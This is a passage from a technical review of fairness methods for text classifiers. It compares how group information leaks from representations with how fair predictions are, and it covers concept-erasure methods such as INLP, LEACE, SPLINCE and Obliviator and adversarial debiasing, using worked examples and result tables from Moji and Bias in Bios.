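Gate shows most clearly that predictions can be fair even when the representation contains group information. Its leakage is 100% because the researchers supplied the group, yet its fairness score is about 90 on both datasets and its accuracy is the highest on both. Balanced training removes the benefit of treating AAE as a sign of happiness. Information about the dialect can then help the classifier interpret a word that AAE and SAE speakers use differently. However, Gate requires a group label for every person it classifies.

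Similarly, FairBatch and ordinary training have fairness scores of 90.6 and 61.2 on Moji, although a probe can recover the dialect about equally well from their vectors, with leakage of 88.4% and 87.9%. The difference in fairness must lie in how the classifiers use the vectors.

On Moji, the contrastive method for all texts reduced leakage to 54.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, yet four methods with much higher leakage had better fairness scores. On Bias in Bios, it had the lowest leakage but also the lowest fairness score, slightly below that of ordinary training. Shen and colleagues suggest that contrastive training works less well when there are many labels. In smaller versions of Bias in Bios, the contrastive methods were among the best at combining accuracy with fairness when there were two occupations, but the worst when there were eight.

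The two guarantees suggest a further reason. Mixing the groups across all texts aims at demographic parity, which GAP does not measure. Mixing them within labels does aim at what GAP measures, but leakage on Bias in Bios was still 84.9%, far above the 63% that the true occupation alone would allow, so the guarantee did not apply.

More recent results on text are also mixed. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) erased information related to users' display names from representations of posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The gap in true positive rates fell in three communities, for example from 5.0 to 2.6 points in Mathematics, but rose from 6.0 to 7.3 in SuperUser.

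### Why accuracy rose on Moji

All seven fairness methods raised accuracy on Moji, by one to four percentage points. Shen and colleagues suggest that these methods act as regularisation, keeping the classifier from fitting too closely to a skew in the training data that is absent from the test set.

The scores for ordinary training and Gate show how large the effect is. The rare combinations are sad AAE tweets and happy SAE tweets. The figures are again based on the assumption that errors are symmetrical between the two sentiments.

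| Method | Accuracy, common combinations | Accuracy, rare combinations | Balanced test set | Same mix as training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.7% | 52.9% | 72.3% | 83.9% |
| Gate | 81.2% | 71.3% | 76.2% | 79.2% |

Gate gains 18 points on the rare combinations and loses about 10 on the common ones. The balanced test set weights the two kinds equally, so Gate scores higher overall. If the test set had the same mix as the training set, with 80% of tweets in the common combinations, ordinary training would score almost five points higher than Gate. On Bias in Bios, where the test set has the same mix as the training set, only Gate was more accurate than ordinary training.

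### What five groups of methods can show

Shen and colleagues also calculated the correlation between how well the representations hid the group and how fair the predictions were. It was 0.072 on Moji and −0.222 on Bias in Bios. Neither correlation is strongly positive, so the results give little support to the assumption that hiding the group leads to fairness.

These numbers are less precise than they look. The researchers sorted the methods into five groups so that similar ones would not count twice. They fitted a normal distribution to the results of each method's five runs and drew 20,000 random points for each group. The extra points add no information about untested methods, so the correlations still rest on five kinds of method.

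Removing one or two methods can reverse the sign of the correlation. On Bias in Bios, the correlation calculated from all eight rows of the table is −0.58, but it is +0.34 without the two contrastive methods. On Moji, it is +0.10 with all eight rows and −0.22 without ordinary training.

These correlations are too unstable to establish that hiding the group and fairness are unrelated in general. They also compare different methods that each change several things at once, so they cannot show what happens when one method hides the group more and more thoroughly. The individual cases are better evidence. Gate shows that predictions can be fair even when the representation does not hide the group, and the contrastive result on Bias in Bios shows that leakage can fall a lot while the gap stays as wide as before. Neither case contradicts the two guarantees, which require complete independence.

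### One representation for several tasks

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that cleaning data once cannot, in general, guarantee that every classifier later trained on it is fair. That guarantee is much of the appeal of a fair representation, because it would let others train classifiers for any purpose. They call a representation fair if every classifier that uses it is fair, even one designed to discriminate.

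Demographic parity is hard to guarantee because the population can change. Any classifier that does not give everyone the same label must label someone in one group positive and someone in the other group negative. In a population made up only of people like these two, the parity gap is 1. This population is extreme, but it shows that whoever designs the representation has to know something about the people it will describe.

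Equalised odds is hard to achieve even if the population stays the same. Suppose 40% of the men and 20% of the women are surgeons. The first task is to find the surgeons, and the second is to find the people who teach. If the representation allows a perfect classifier for teaching, that classifier must also satisfy equalised odds when used to find surgeons. The share who teach must therefore be the same for male and female surgeons, say 50%, and the same for men and women who are not surgeons, say 10%.

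| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons who teach | 20% | 10% |
| Others who teach | 6% | 8% |
| Surgeons as a share of those who teach | 77% | 56% |

The representation also allows the perfect surgeon classifier. If someone uses this classifier to look for teachers, it finds 77% of the men who teach but only 56% of the women, so it violates equalised odds.

Other percentages would not help. Let p be the share of surgeons who teach and q the share of other people who do. In a group with base rate π, the ratio of surgeons to others among those who teach is

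(p / q) × π / (1 − π)

Among those who do not teach, the ratio is (1 − p) / (1 − q) instead of p / q. If π differs between the groups, at least one of these ratios also differs, unless the two tasks have identical or exactly opposite labels. A representation therefore cannot both allow perfect accuracy on the two tasks and guarantee equalised odds for them. *Inherent Limitations of Multi-Task Fair Representations* (Lechner and Ben-David, 2022) gives a later version of this result.

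The theorem depends on the strict definition of a fair representation. A developer looking for teachers does not have to use a surgeon classifier, and a perfect teacher classifier would satisfy equalised odds on its own task. The theorem rules out a representation that protects against every possible user, but it does not rule out fair predictions by a developer who knows the task and wants to be fair. It also concerns only perfect accuracy, so it does not determine how well a representation can serve two tasks when small errors are allowed.

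Lechner and colleagues also prove that a feature can make the most accurate classifier fairer when combined with some features and less fair when combined with others. Dialect is a plausible example, because it can help a classifier interpret a word correctly but can also serve as a shortcut for predicting the label. Whether removing dialect makes the classifier fairer therefore depends on the other features in the vector.

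### Biased associations and unequal performance

A representation can also contain stereotypes about a group, such as linking "nurse" more closely to "woman" than to "man". *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) argues that such association bias is independent of how well a model works for members of the group.

In a hypothetical example, people in the north, east, west and south of a country write messages with positive, negative or neutral sentiment. Southerners use the word "northern" only in negative messages, and northerners never use it. A classifier trained on these messages learns to associate "northern" with negative sentiment. Removing this association does not change predictions for northerners, because they never use the word. It makes the classifier less accurate for southerners, whose use of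 the word does indicate negative sentiment.

Correcting how a model treats a word associated with a group would help the group's members only if they used the word more often than others or differently. Cabello and colleagues doubt that members generally do. They cite a study of Twitter in which Democrats mentioned Trump and the Republican Party more often than Republicans did. They acknowledge reclaimed slurs as an exception.

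They also tested 13 language models, including versions of BERT. They measured association bias in three ways, by comparing how strongly each model linked occupations with men and with women. They measured performance in two ways, by comparing how well each model's guesses for a missing word matched the choices of male and female participants. The measures of association bias often disagreed, and none had a clear relationship with the performance gaps. RoBERTa-base, for example, had one of the stronger biases on one association measure but the smallest gap on one performance measure.

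Cabello and colleagues report only whether each correlation was positive or negative. For the two measures in the RoBERTa example, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.05 between the sizes of the bias and the gap. The test covered only 13 models, with gaps of less than two percentage points, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

The argument applies better to authors than to the people a text describes. An AAE speaker's tweet may contain no word for any group, so changing the associations of such words may not affect it. But a woman's biography usually contains "she", and a classifier that associates "she" with nurses can mislabel a female surgeon as a direct result.

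## Removing group information from a finished representation

Concept erasure changes vectors that an encoder has already produced so that probes can no longer predict a chosen attribute from them. The encoder stays the same. A developer needs only the vectors and a group label for each training text, so erasure also works when a company sells its encoder's vectors without releasing the model.

The simplest eraser removes a single direction. If w is a direction of length 1, the eraser replaces each vector z by

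z′ = z − (w·z)w

The number w·z measures how far z extends along w, and the subtraction makes it 0 for every text. Early work on word vectors chose w by hand, for example as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". *Null It Out* found that gender information occupies dozens to hundreds of directions, so removing one or a few leaves much of it in place.

### Iterative null-space projection

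The method in *Null It Out*, iterative null-space projection (INLP), learns the directions from data:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the group from the vectors, and scale its weights to a direction w of length 1.
2. Replace every vector z by z − (w·z)w. The probe now gives every text the same score.
3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors and remove its direction too. Repeat until no linear probe beats guessing the larger group.
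4. Keep the encoder fixed and retrain the classification layer on the final vectors.

The null space of a probe is the set of vectors z for which w·z = 0, and step 2 moves every vector to the nearest point in that set. With two groups, each round removes one dimension.

INLP protects only against linear probes. In a test on word vectors, a linear classifier separated male-leaning from female-leaning words with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after 35 rounds, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. On Bias in Bios, Shen and colleagues' nonlinear probes recovered gender almost as well after INLP as before.

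A refinement trains each round's probe only on texts that share one randomly chosen label, such as nurse. This helps because hiding gender across the whole dataset can leave it detectable among nurses, and fairness measures such as GAP compare people within an occupation. The probe also can't use occupation as a clue to gender, because everyone in its training data has the same occupation.

### When projection mixes the two signals

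INLP assumes that a probe for the group finds the group's direction. But Kumar and colleagues proved that a maximum-margin probe can also give weight to task features. The following invented example, based on their illustration, shows what happens when INLP removes a direction that mixes group and task features. Each vector has a task feature t (positive for nurses, negative for surgeons) followed by a group feature g (positive for women, negative for men).

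| Training biography | (t, g) | Distance from probe's boundary | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse, gender hard to detect | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | (0, 0) |
| Male surgeon, gender hard to detect | (−0.6, −0.8) | 1.0 | (0, 0) |
| Female nurse, gender obvious | (1, 2) | 2.2 | (−0.32, 0.24) |
| Male nurse, gender obvious | (1, −2) | 1.0 | (1.6, −1.2) |

The group feature alone would identify everyone's gender. But the first two biographies are only 2 apart, so the largest possible margin is 1, and only the direction w = (0.6, 0.8) achieves it. For the female nurse at (1, 2), w·z = 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. INLP subtracts 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76), which leaves (−0.32, 0.24). For the male nurse at (1, −2), w·z = −1, so INLP leaves (1.6, −1.2).

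Suppose the occupation classifier uses only t, so it was fair before the projection. It labelled both people nurses then, but now it labels the woman a surgeon and the man a nurse, although their original task features were identical. If the probe had found the true group direction, (0, 1), both vectors would have become (1, 0).

Retraining the classifier cannot undo the damage. The projected vectors all lie on one line, and their positions depend only on 0.8t − 0.6g, a mixture of occupation and gender. The four positions are 0, 0, −0.4 and 2. A probe that labels people with positive positions men and the rest women is right about three of the four, so INLP continues. Its second projection removes the only remaining dimension and turns every vector into (0, 0).

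Kumar and colleagues prove a theorem about representations that consist of separate task and group features. They assume that the group features predict the group perfectly, and that the task features also predict it for the examples nearest the boundary of the best probe that uses only group features. Under these assumptions, the first projection damages the task features, and later projections cannot reverse the damage. If the probe uses only task features, the projection damages those and leaves the group features unchanged. Each further round shortens the vectors if the new probe finds a direction that earlier rounds have not removed, so enough rounds can destroy all the information.

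### Classifiers that had never used the group

To test this on real text, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on examples with only one value of the unwanted attribute, so the classifiers could not learn to rely on it. A successful eraser would not change their predictions. Three tasks used RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT: detecting contradictions between sentences, with negation words as the unwanted attribute; detecting whether a tweet mentions another user, with the author's gender as the attribute; and classifying a tweet's sentiment, with dialect as the attribute. In a fourth, artificial task, the classifier detected number words and the attribute was sentence length.

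The researchers then ran INLP on data with different values of κ, the share of examples whose label and attribute follow the skewed pairing. On the artificial task, accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every κ, and it fell faster when κ was higher. On the contradiction task, it fell to chance at every κ above 0.5. On both tweet tasks, it fell below 60%.

A natural safeguard is to stop INLP when task accuracy starts to drop. On the artificial task with κ = 0.8, accuracy started to drop after several rounds, and by then the classifier relied on the attribute it had previously ignored. Changing the sentence length shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

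These results also undermine amnesic probing, which tests whether a classifier uses an attribute by erasing the attribute with INLP and checking whether accuracy falls. Here accuracy fell even though none of the classifiers had used the attribute.

The main experiments kept the classification layer frozen, which is harsher than the procedure in *Null It Out*. In Shen and colleagues' comparison on Bias in Bios, INLP improved fairness without lowering accuracy. INLP can help in practice, but developers cannot assume it removes only group information.

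### LEACE and the smallest sufficient change

LEACE replaces the sequence of probes with a single calculation. Its starting point is an exact condition: no linear probe can extract anything about the group if and only if every entry of the changed vector has zero covariance with the group. If Σ_zA is the list of covariances between the original entries and the group, and P is the matrix that changes the vectors, the condition is

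PΣ_zA = 0

Many matrices satisfy this, including the one that turns every vector into zero. LEACE picks the one that minimises the average squared distance between the original and changed vectors. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, give the solution for vectors with an average of zero:

P = W⁺UUᵀW

The matrix W rescales the data so that all directions have the same variance and are uncorrelated. UUᵀ removes the direction that covaries with the group in the rescaled data, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. With two groups, LEACE removes only one dimension.

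In Moji's skewed training set, 80% of AAE tweets and 20% of SAE tweets are happy. Suppose an encoder stores sentiment as t (1 for happy, −1 for sad) and dialect as g (1 for AAE, −1 for SAE). The average t is then 0.6 for AAE and −0.6 for SAE. LEACE subtracts from each entry the part that dialect predicts, which turns (t, g) into (t − 0.6g, 0).

| Tweets | Share of training set | Original | After LEACE | After SPLINCE |
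|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy, AAE | 40% | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0) | (0.625, 0.375) |
| Happy, SAE | 10% | (1, −1) | (1.6, 0) | (2.5, 1.5) |
| Sad, AAE | 10% | (−1, 1) | (−1.6, 0) | (−2.5, −1.5) |
| Sad, SAE | 40% | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0) | (−0.625, −0.375) |

After LEACE, the average vector is (0, 0) in both dialects, so the condition holds. The first entry is still positive for all happy tweets and negative for all sad ones, so a linear classifier can find the sentiment. But a nonlinear probe can recover the dialect perfectly, because 0.4 and −1.6 occur only in AAE and the other two values only in SAE.

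LEACE has also weakened the task signal. The covariance between the first entry and sentiment has fallen from 1 to 0.64, and the common combinations now lie close to the boundary, where a little noise would cause errors.

### Keeping the covariance with the task

SPLINCE, the method that Holsteg and colleagues propose (also called SPLICE), adds a second condition to LEACE. The changed vectors must have exactly the same covariance with the task label as the original ones:

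PΣ_zA = 0 and PΣ_zY = Σ_zY

Among the matrices that meet both conditions, SPLINCE again uses the one that changes the vectors least. Such a matrix exists as long as the task and group covariances do not point in the same direction. In the Moji example, SPLINCE restores the first entry's covariance with sentiment to 1.

The table also shows why this may make no difference. SPLINCE's first entry is LEACE's multiplied by 1.5625, and its second entry is a fixed fraction of the first, so a retrained classifier can compensate by changing its weights. Holsteg and colleagues prove more generally that if two projections remove the same directions, a linear classifier retrained without regularisation makes the same predictions after either.

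SPLINCE can therefore help in two situations. One is when the last layer is retrained with regularisation, a penalty on large weights that makes weak signals harder to use. The other is when the last layer is left unchanged, which is common with large language models.

The researchers tested the first situation on a version of Bias in Bios where the classifier had to distinguish professors from everyone else. They varied how strongly being a professor correlated with being a man in the training data, and tested on data without this correlation. As the correlation grew, SPLINCE increasingly outperformed LEACE, in both overall accuracy and accuracy on the combination of label and gender where the classifier did worst.

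For the second situation, they used prompts about people with a given occupation and measured how strongly Meta's Llama models favoured "he" over "she" as the next word. Each occupation had one score for male stereotypes, high for "plumber", and another for factual gender, high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". In the original Llama 2 7B, an extra point on the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59, and an extra point on the factual score multiplied them by 15.7. Both erasers brought the stereotype multiplier below 1. LEACE lowered the factual multiplier to 12.1, while SPLINCE raised it to 24.3. In Llama 3 8B, the factual multiplier fell from 19.0 to 7.7 with LEACE and to 13.4 with SPLINCE.

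So preserving the covariance protected factual gender better than LEACE did, but it did not keep the model's behaviour constant. It can also distort the vectors. In the example, it moves happy SAE tweets from (1, −1) to (2.5, 1.5). Holsteg and colleagues report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in a model's middle layers, and they have no theory that predicts when it will outperform LEACE.

### Nonlinear erasure with Obliviator

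To stop nonlinear probes, an eraser has to make the vectors independent of the group, which is a much stronger requirement than equal averages. Obliviator, the method that Akbari and colleagues introduced, uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) both to remove the group and to preserve other content. In round i, it trains a small network that turns the current vectors X_i into new vectors Z and minimises

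HSIC(Z, A) − τ₁HSIC(Z, X) − τ₂HSIC(Z, X_i) − τ₃HSIC(Z, Y)

X is the original vector, and the weights τ control how much each term counts. The first term penalises dependence on the group, and the others reward dependence on the original content, the current content and the task label. When there are no task labels, Obliviator omits the last term, and the authors call this version unsupervised.

Each round has two steps:

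1. Train the network on this objective for a few passes through the data.
2. Find smooth functions of Z that covary as strongly as possible with X, X_i and Y but have zero covariance with the group. The values of these functions become the input to the next round.

The second step makes task content easier for the next network to extract. When the researchers trained a single network on the same objective without the loop, accuracy at predicting gender on Bias in Bios first fell, then levelled off and oscillated well above chance.

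That experiment also showed that a weak probe can miss information that remains after erasure. After erasure with one four-layer network, neural probes predicted gender no better than chance, while a support vector machine, another kind of nonlinear classifier, predicted it correctly about 80% of the time. After the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the neural probes could recover gender too. The researchers therefore measured leakage as the best result of ten probes.

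By that measure, Obliviator brought leakage close to chance on Bias in Bios and on two tweet datasets. The best earlier method on each dataset left leakage 12 to 14 points above chance with vectors from a fine-tuned BERT. Obliviator also reduced GAP from 0.157 to 0.046 on Bias in Bios with frozen BERT vectors.

The last of the group information took the longest to remove. With a fine-tuned BERT and no occupation labels, Obliviator took less than three minutes to reduce the accuracy of predicting gender from 99.4% to 63%, and about 70 more minutes to reduce it to chance.

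### What separation costs on skewed data

The clearest evidence of what is lost in erasure comes from an experiment in which Akbari and colleagues varied only the skew. They used tweets labeled for sentiment and dialect, as in Moji, and vectors from DeepMoji, a network trained using emoji. At 80% skew, 80% of the happy tweets were in AAE and 80% of the sad ones in SAE. They then erased dialect in stages with the unsupervised version of Obliviator. The table gives results before erasure and at the stages where probes recovered the dialect 65% and 55% of the time.

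| Skew | Sentiment accuracy, before | At 65% | At 55% | GAP, before | At 65% | At 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced) | 75.4 | 74.8 | 74.5 | 0.136 | 0.092 | 0.091 |
| 60% | 75.6 | 72.9 | 69.6 | 0.241 | 0.095 | 0.105 |
| 70% | 74.2 | 68.8 | 62.8 | 0.321 | 0.125 | 0.092 |
| 80% | 72.4 | 64.1 | 57.8 | 0.382 | 0.092 | 0.092 |

On balanced data, near-complete erasure of dialect information lowered sentiment accuracy by less than one point. At 80% skew, it lowered accuracy by 14.6 points and left the classifier not much better than guessing. In skewed data, any feature that reveals sentiment also helps predict dialect, so erasing dialect also removes some of the evidence of sentiment. The researchers add that a skewed sample gives a biased estimate of the true dependence between vector and group.

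The final stage of erasure did little to improve fairness. At 80% skew, reducing dialect accuracy from 65% to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy by another six points and left GAP at 0.092. In Shen and colleagues' comparison on Moji, FairBatch, which adjusts training instead of hiding the group, reached about the same GAP with 75.1% accuracy.

The skew does not make the whole loss of accuracy unavoidable. Suppose a classifier is right about 75% of the tweets in every combination of sentiment and dialect. In training data with 80% skew, it would label 65% of the AAE tweets and 35% of the SAE tweets happy. If it changed predictions at random until both shares were 50%, its output would be independent of dialect in those data, and it would still be right about 69% of the tweets in a balanced test set. Obliviator's accuracy was much lower, at 57.8%. One likely reason is that it ran without sentiment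 labels, so its objective did not favor preserving sentiment over other content.

### Two other nonlinear erasers

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, return to projections but choose them by density matching. Their method, LEOPARD, keeps a chosen number of dimensions, r, and searches for the projection that makes the two groups' distributions as similar as possible. It measures the difference between them by the maximum mean discrepancy:

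MMD² = average similarity within group 0 + average similarity within group 1 − 2 × average similarity between the groups

With a Gaussian kernel as the similarity, this measure is zero only if the two distributions are identical. LEOPARD works better after LEACE has removed the linear signal. A smaller r removes more group information, but also more of the other information in the representation.

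Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a vector and then reconstruct it. The encoder turns the original vector x into a shorter vector z. The decoder receives z together with the group label a and tries to recover x. Training minimises

average of ‖x − decoder(z, a)‖² + λ × HSIC(Z, A)

The decoder already has the group label, so z does not need to contain it, and the HSIC term penalises any dependence between the two. z must carry everything else in x for the reconstruction to be accurate. The researchers prove that if reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of the group label, then z retains as much information about x as any deterministic representation independent of the group can. The method needs no task labels.

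The table compares the methods on Bias in Bios, using vectors from a frozen BERT. The figures for Obliviator and the autoencoder are approximate and come from Simai and colleagues.

| Method | Uses occupation labels to erase | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | – | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, r = 150 | No | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator, unsupervised | No | 56% | 56% |
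| Obliviator, supervised | Yes | 56% | 61% |
| Autoencoder | No | 56% | 74% |

At similar leakage, occupation accuracy was about 13 points higher with the autoencoder than with supervised Obliviator. LEOPARD's figures are less comparable, because Saillenfest and Lemberger used a simpler probe that may have missed some of the remaining gender signal. The autoencoder's main results come only from neural probes, although Simai and colleagues also ran other probes and a statistical test of independence.

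On tweets, the autoencoder matched supervised Obliviator at detecting mentions of other users and did better on sentiment at low leakage. Saillenfest and Lemberger tested LEOPARD on DeepMoji vectors from a balanced set of tweets, a setup close to the balanced condition of Obliviator's skew experiment. LEOPARD reduced dialect accuracy to 57.2%, but sentiment accuracy also fell from 75.8% to 70.2%, a larger loss than Obliviator's. Saillenfest and Lemberger suggest that a linear projection has to remove many dimensions when the vectors encode dialect nonlinearly.

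Erasing group information less completely can give a better tradeoff between fairness and accuracy. With r = 250, LEOPARD reduced GAP on Bias in Bios from 0.156 to 0.106, and occupation accuracy was 70.1%. With r = 50, GAP fell further, to 0.082, but accuracy dropped to 54.1%.

### Whether the cost lies in the model or the world

Akbari and colleagues also applied Obliviator to biographies encoded by language models more capable than BERT. When it used occupation labels with DeepSeek-LLM-7B, accuracy in predicting occupation fell only mildly as accuracy in predicting gender approached chance, a clear improvement on the BERT result. The researchers infer that the trade-off between removing gender and predicting occupation reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a link between gender and occupation in the world.

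The comparison supports part of this inference. The biographies were the same, so the difference must come from the vectors and how well the eraser handles them. Pont and Garth (2026) provide related evidence in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*. They measure how much erasing one concept with LEACE reduces a probe's ability to recover another, then transform the vectors to reduce this interference. Applying this transformation before existing erasers raised accuracy on the worst-served combination by 21.89 points on average, at comparable leakage.

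The results also depend on the choice of eraser. In tests by Simai and colleagues, the better version of Obliviator left occupation accuracy at about 61% with BERT and 70% with DeepSeek, and gender accuracy at 56% and 57%. With the autoencoder, occupation accuracy was 74% and 76%. The gap between the two language models was nine points with Obliviator but only two with the autoencoder, so much of the apparent disadvantage of BERT's vectors came from Obliviator.

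The performance lost to erasure also depends on the data. In the skew experiment, which used DeepMoji throughout, the loss rose from about one point to almost fifteen as dialect and sentiment became more correlated. That correlation is in the labels, so no encoder can remove it.

The base rates in Bias in Bios roughly limit how accurate a classifier can be if its predictions are independent of gender. A perfect classifier would have a demographic parity gap of about 18 points, so with independent predictions, the error rates for women and men must add up to at least that much. Accuracy is highest if all these errors fall on women, who are 46% of the dataset, and even then it cannot exceed about 92%. Current classifiers are about 80% accurate before erasure, so an eraser could in principle remove gender information without lowering their accuracy much. A nearly perfect classifier would have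 to lose several points, however well its encoder separated the two signals.

A simulation by Simai and colleagues shows that erasing group information also removes information correlated with the group. They generated vectors from a group label and three hidden numbers, and made the group depend more and more on the first number. After erasure, probes could do no better than guess the group, however strong the dependence. They could still recover the other two numbers almost perfectly, but the first became steadily harder to recover as its link with the group grew stronger. Occupation in biographies is like the first number because it is correlated with gender in the data themselves.

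## Training the encoder to hide the group

Concept erasure changes vectors after an encoder has produced them. A developer who can train the encoder can also penalise it during training for storing the group. Adversarial training bases this penalty on how well a second network can predict the group. Contrastive training bases it on how similar the vectors of different texts are.

### Encoder, classifier and adversary

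Adversarial training involves three networks. The encoder turns a text into a vector Z, the task classifier predicts the label from Z, and the adversary predicts the group from Z. Let L_task and L_adv be the prediction losses of the classifier and the adversary. Training adjusts the adversary to minimise L_adv, and adjusts the encoder and the classifier to minimise

L_task − λL_adv

The encoder's loss therefore falls when its vectors help the classifier and when they mislead the adversary. The weight λ sets how much misleading the adversary counts. Each training step runs in this order:

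1. The encoder turns a batch of texts into vectors, and the classifier and the adversary make their predictions.
2. The program calculates both losses and their gradients, which give the rate at which a loss would change with each weight.
3. The classifier's weights move to lower L_task, and the adversary's weights move to lower L_adv.
4. The encoder's weights move to lower L_task and to raise L_adv.

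Elazar and Goldberg combine steps 3 and 4 in one update by placing a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. This layer passes the vectors on unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. The adversary trains normally, while the encoder's weights change in the direction that increases the adversary's loss.

Suppose raising one entry of a vector would lower the task loss at a rate of 0.1 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.4. The combined loss changes at a rate of −0.1 + 0.4λ. With λ = 0.1 this is −0.06, so training raises the entry. With λ = 1 it is +0.3, so training lowers the entry, which removes some evidence about the task.

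### A blind adversary and a successful probe

Elazar and Goldberg tested whether an encoder still contains information about the group when its adversary can't predict it. They trained encoders on balanced tweets, froze them, and trained a new probe with the same architecture as the adversary to predict the group. One of their datasets was the dialect data used to build Moji. The other contained tweets by 436 users. Annotators had determined these users' gender and age, partly from LinkedIn profiles.

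The adversaries ended at around 50% accuracy on every task, as expected if no information about the group remained. The new probes were more accurate. On sentiment and dialect, the adversary had an accuracy of 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, while the new probe had an accuracy of 56.0%.

| Task and group | Task accuracy, no adversary | With adversary | Leakage, no adversary | With adversary |
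|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, dialect | 67.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions of users, dialect | 81.2% | 81.5% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions of users, gender | 77.5% | 75.6% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions of users, age | 74.7% | 72.5% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The group was harder for the probes to detect because they were trained on the same tweets from which the encoder had learned to hide it. When Elazar and Goldberg trained the probes on 166,000 new tweets, dialect leakage from the sentiment encoder rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. Probes trained and tested on separate portions of the encoder's own training data still reached between 58.1% and 64.3%, so memorisation of the training tweets does not explain the leakage.

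Part of the explanation may be that the encoder keeps changing while the adversary trains. Suppose the adversary predicts AAE whenever a certain entry of the encoding is positive. The encoder can raise the adversary's loss by reversing the sign of that entry, which ruins the adversary's accuracy but leaves the dialect just as easy to predict from the encoding. A new probe is trained on a frozen encoder, so it can learn the reversed rule.

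Rare words seem to matter too. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the experiment ten times and collected the tweets whose dialect at least nine of the ten probes classified correctly, such as "Going over Bae house". The words in these tweets were rarer in the training data than the words in tweets that only half the probes classified correctly. The researchers suspect that the vectors for rare words received too few updates to lose their link with a dialect.

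### Stronger and more varied adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried to reduce leakage by strengthening the adversary. Enlarging its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 helped with gender and age but not with dialect in the sentiment task. Raising λ to 5 stopped the sentiment classifier from learning. Using five adversaries with different random starting weights reduced dialect leakage to 54.8%, but using ten kept the model from learning the main task.

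On skewed data, one adversary lowered dialect leakage from 73.5% to 60.6% and sentiment accuracy from 79.5% to 76.8%. Five adversaries lowered leakage to 58.6% and accuracy to 71.5%. Larger adversaries were less effective, leaving leakage between 63.8% and 69.4%. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018), an early paper on the technique, describes training as "hard to get right" and quick to diverge with the wrong settings.

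Several adversaries add little if they all learn to look for the same clue. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, therefore added a difference loss for each pair of adversaries:

L_diff = λ_diff × Σ ‖HᵢᵀHⱼ‖², over all pairs i ≠ j

Hᵢ holds the hidden vectors that adversary i computes for a batch of texts. The product HᵢᵀHⱼ is zero when the two adversaries' hidden features are uncorrelated, so the loss pushes each adversary towards a different aspect of the representation. The experiment on Moji used three adversaries and averaged the results of ten runs. The true negative rate is the share of texts without the positive label that the classifier classifies correctly.

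| Method | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rate | Gap in true negative rate | Leakage, hidden vector | Leakage, output scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.6% | 31.8 | 48.4 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| INLP | 68.5% | 25.1 | 40.7 | 66.6% | 66.2% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 | 28.6 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 | 31.8 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 8.4 | 24.7 | 84.5% | 61.1% |

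Diversity reduced both gaps and made the results more stable across runs, but it barely changed how well a linear probe could recover dialect from the hidden vector. INLP hid the dialect far better but was much less fair, so the gains from adversarial training on Moji did not come from hiding the group. The lower leakage from the output scores suggests that the classification layer came to rely less on dialect. Han and colleagues blame part of the remaining leakage on their pretrained encoder, DeepMoji, which they kept fixed beneath two trainable layers.

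The gap of 8.4 points also overstates how well the method works, because the gap on the other sentiment was still 24.7 points. Combining the two with the GAP formula gives about 0.18, down from 0.41.

Later results with adversarial training vary widely. In *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations*, Shen and colleagues used three diverse adversaries on Moji and got a GAP of 0.306. On Bias in Bios, the same method gave a GAP of 0.168, compared with 0.167 for ordinary training, and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. In their 2022 comparison, adversarial training had a GAP of 0.094 on Bias in Bios, with almost no loss of accuracy. These differences are consistent with the warnings about unstable training, and they make any single result for the method weak evidence.

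### How an encoder can defeat the adversary and still use the group

Kumar and colleagues prove that the problem has causes beyond poor optimisation. In their model, a fixed encoder supplies task features t and group features g, and a trainable linear layer combines them into a new representation ζ. Ideally, the layer would use only t. A linear classifier and a linear adversary both take ζ as input.

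The four training biographies from the earlier maximum-margin example also illustrate this result. Let ζ be a single number, positive for nurses and negative for surgeons.

| Biography | t | g | Clean layer, ζ = t | Mixed layer, ζ = (t + g)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse, weak evidence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Male surgeon, weak evidence | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 |
| Male nurse, strong evidence | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
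| Female surgeon, strong evidence | −3 | 1 | −3 | −1.41 |

An adversary that guesses gender from the sign of ζ is right about two of the four people with either layer. As before, mixing in gender gives the occupation classifier a larger margin, so the task loss is lower with the mixed layer. In this example, no adversary could do better than chance on the mixed layer, because the women and the men have the same two values of ζ.

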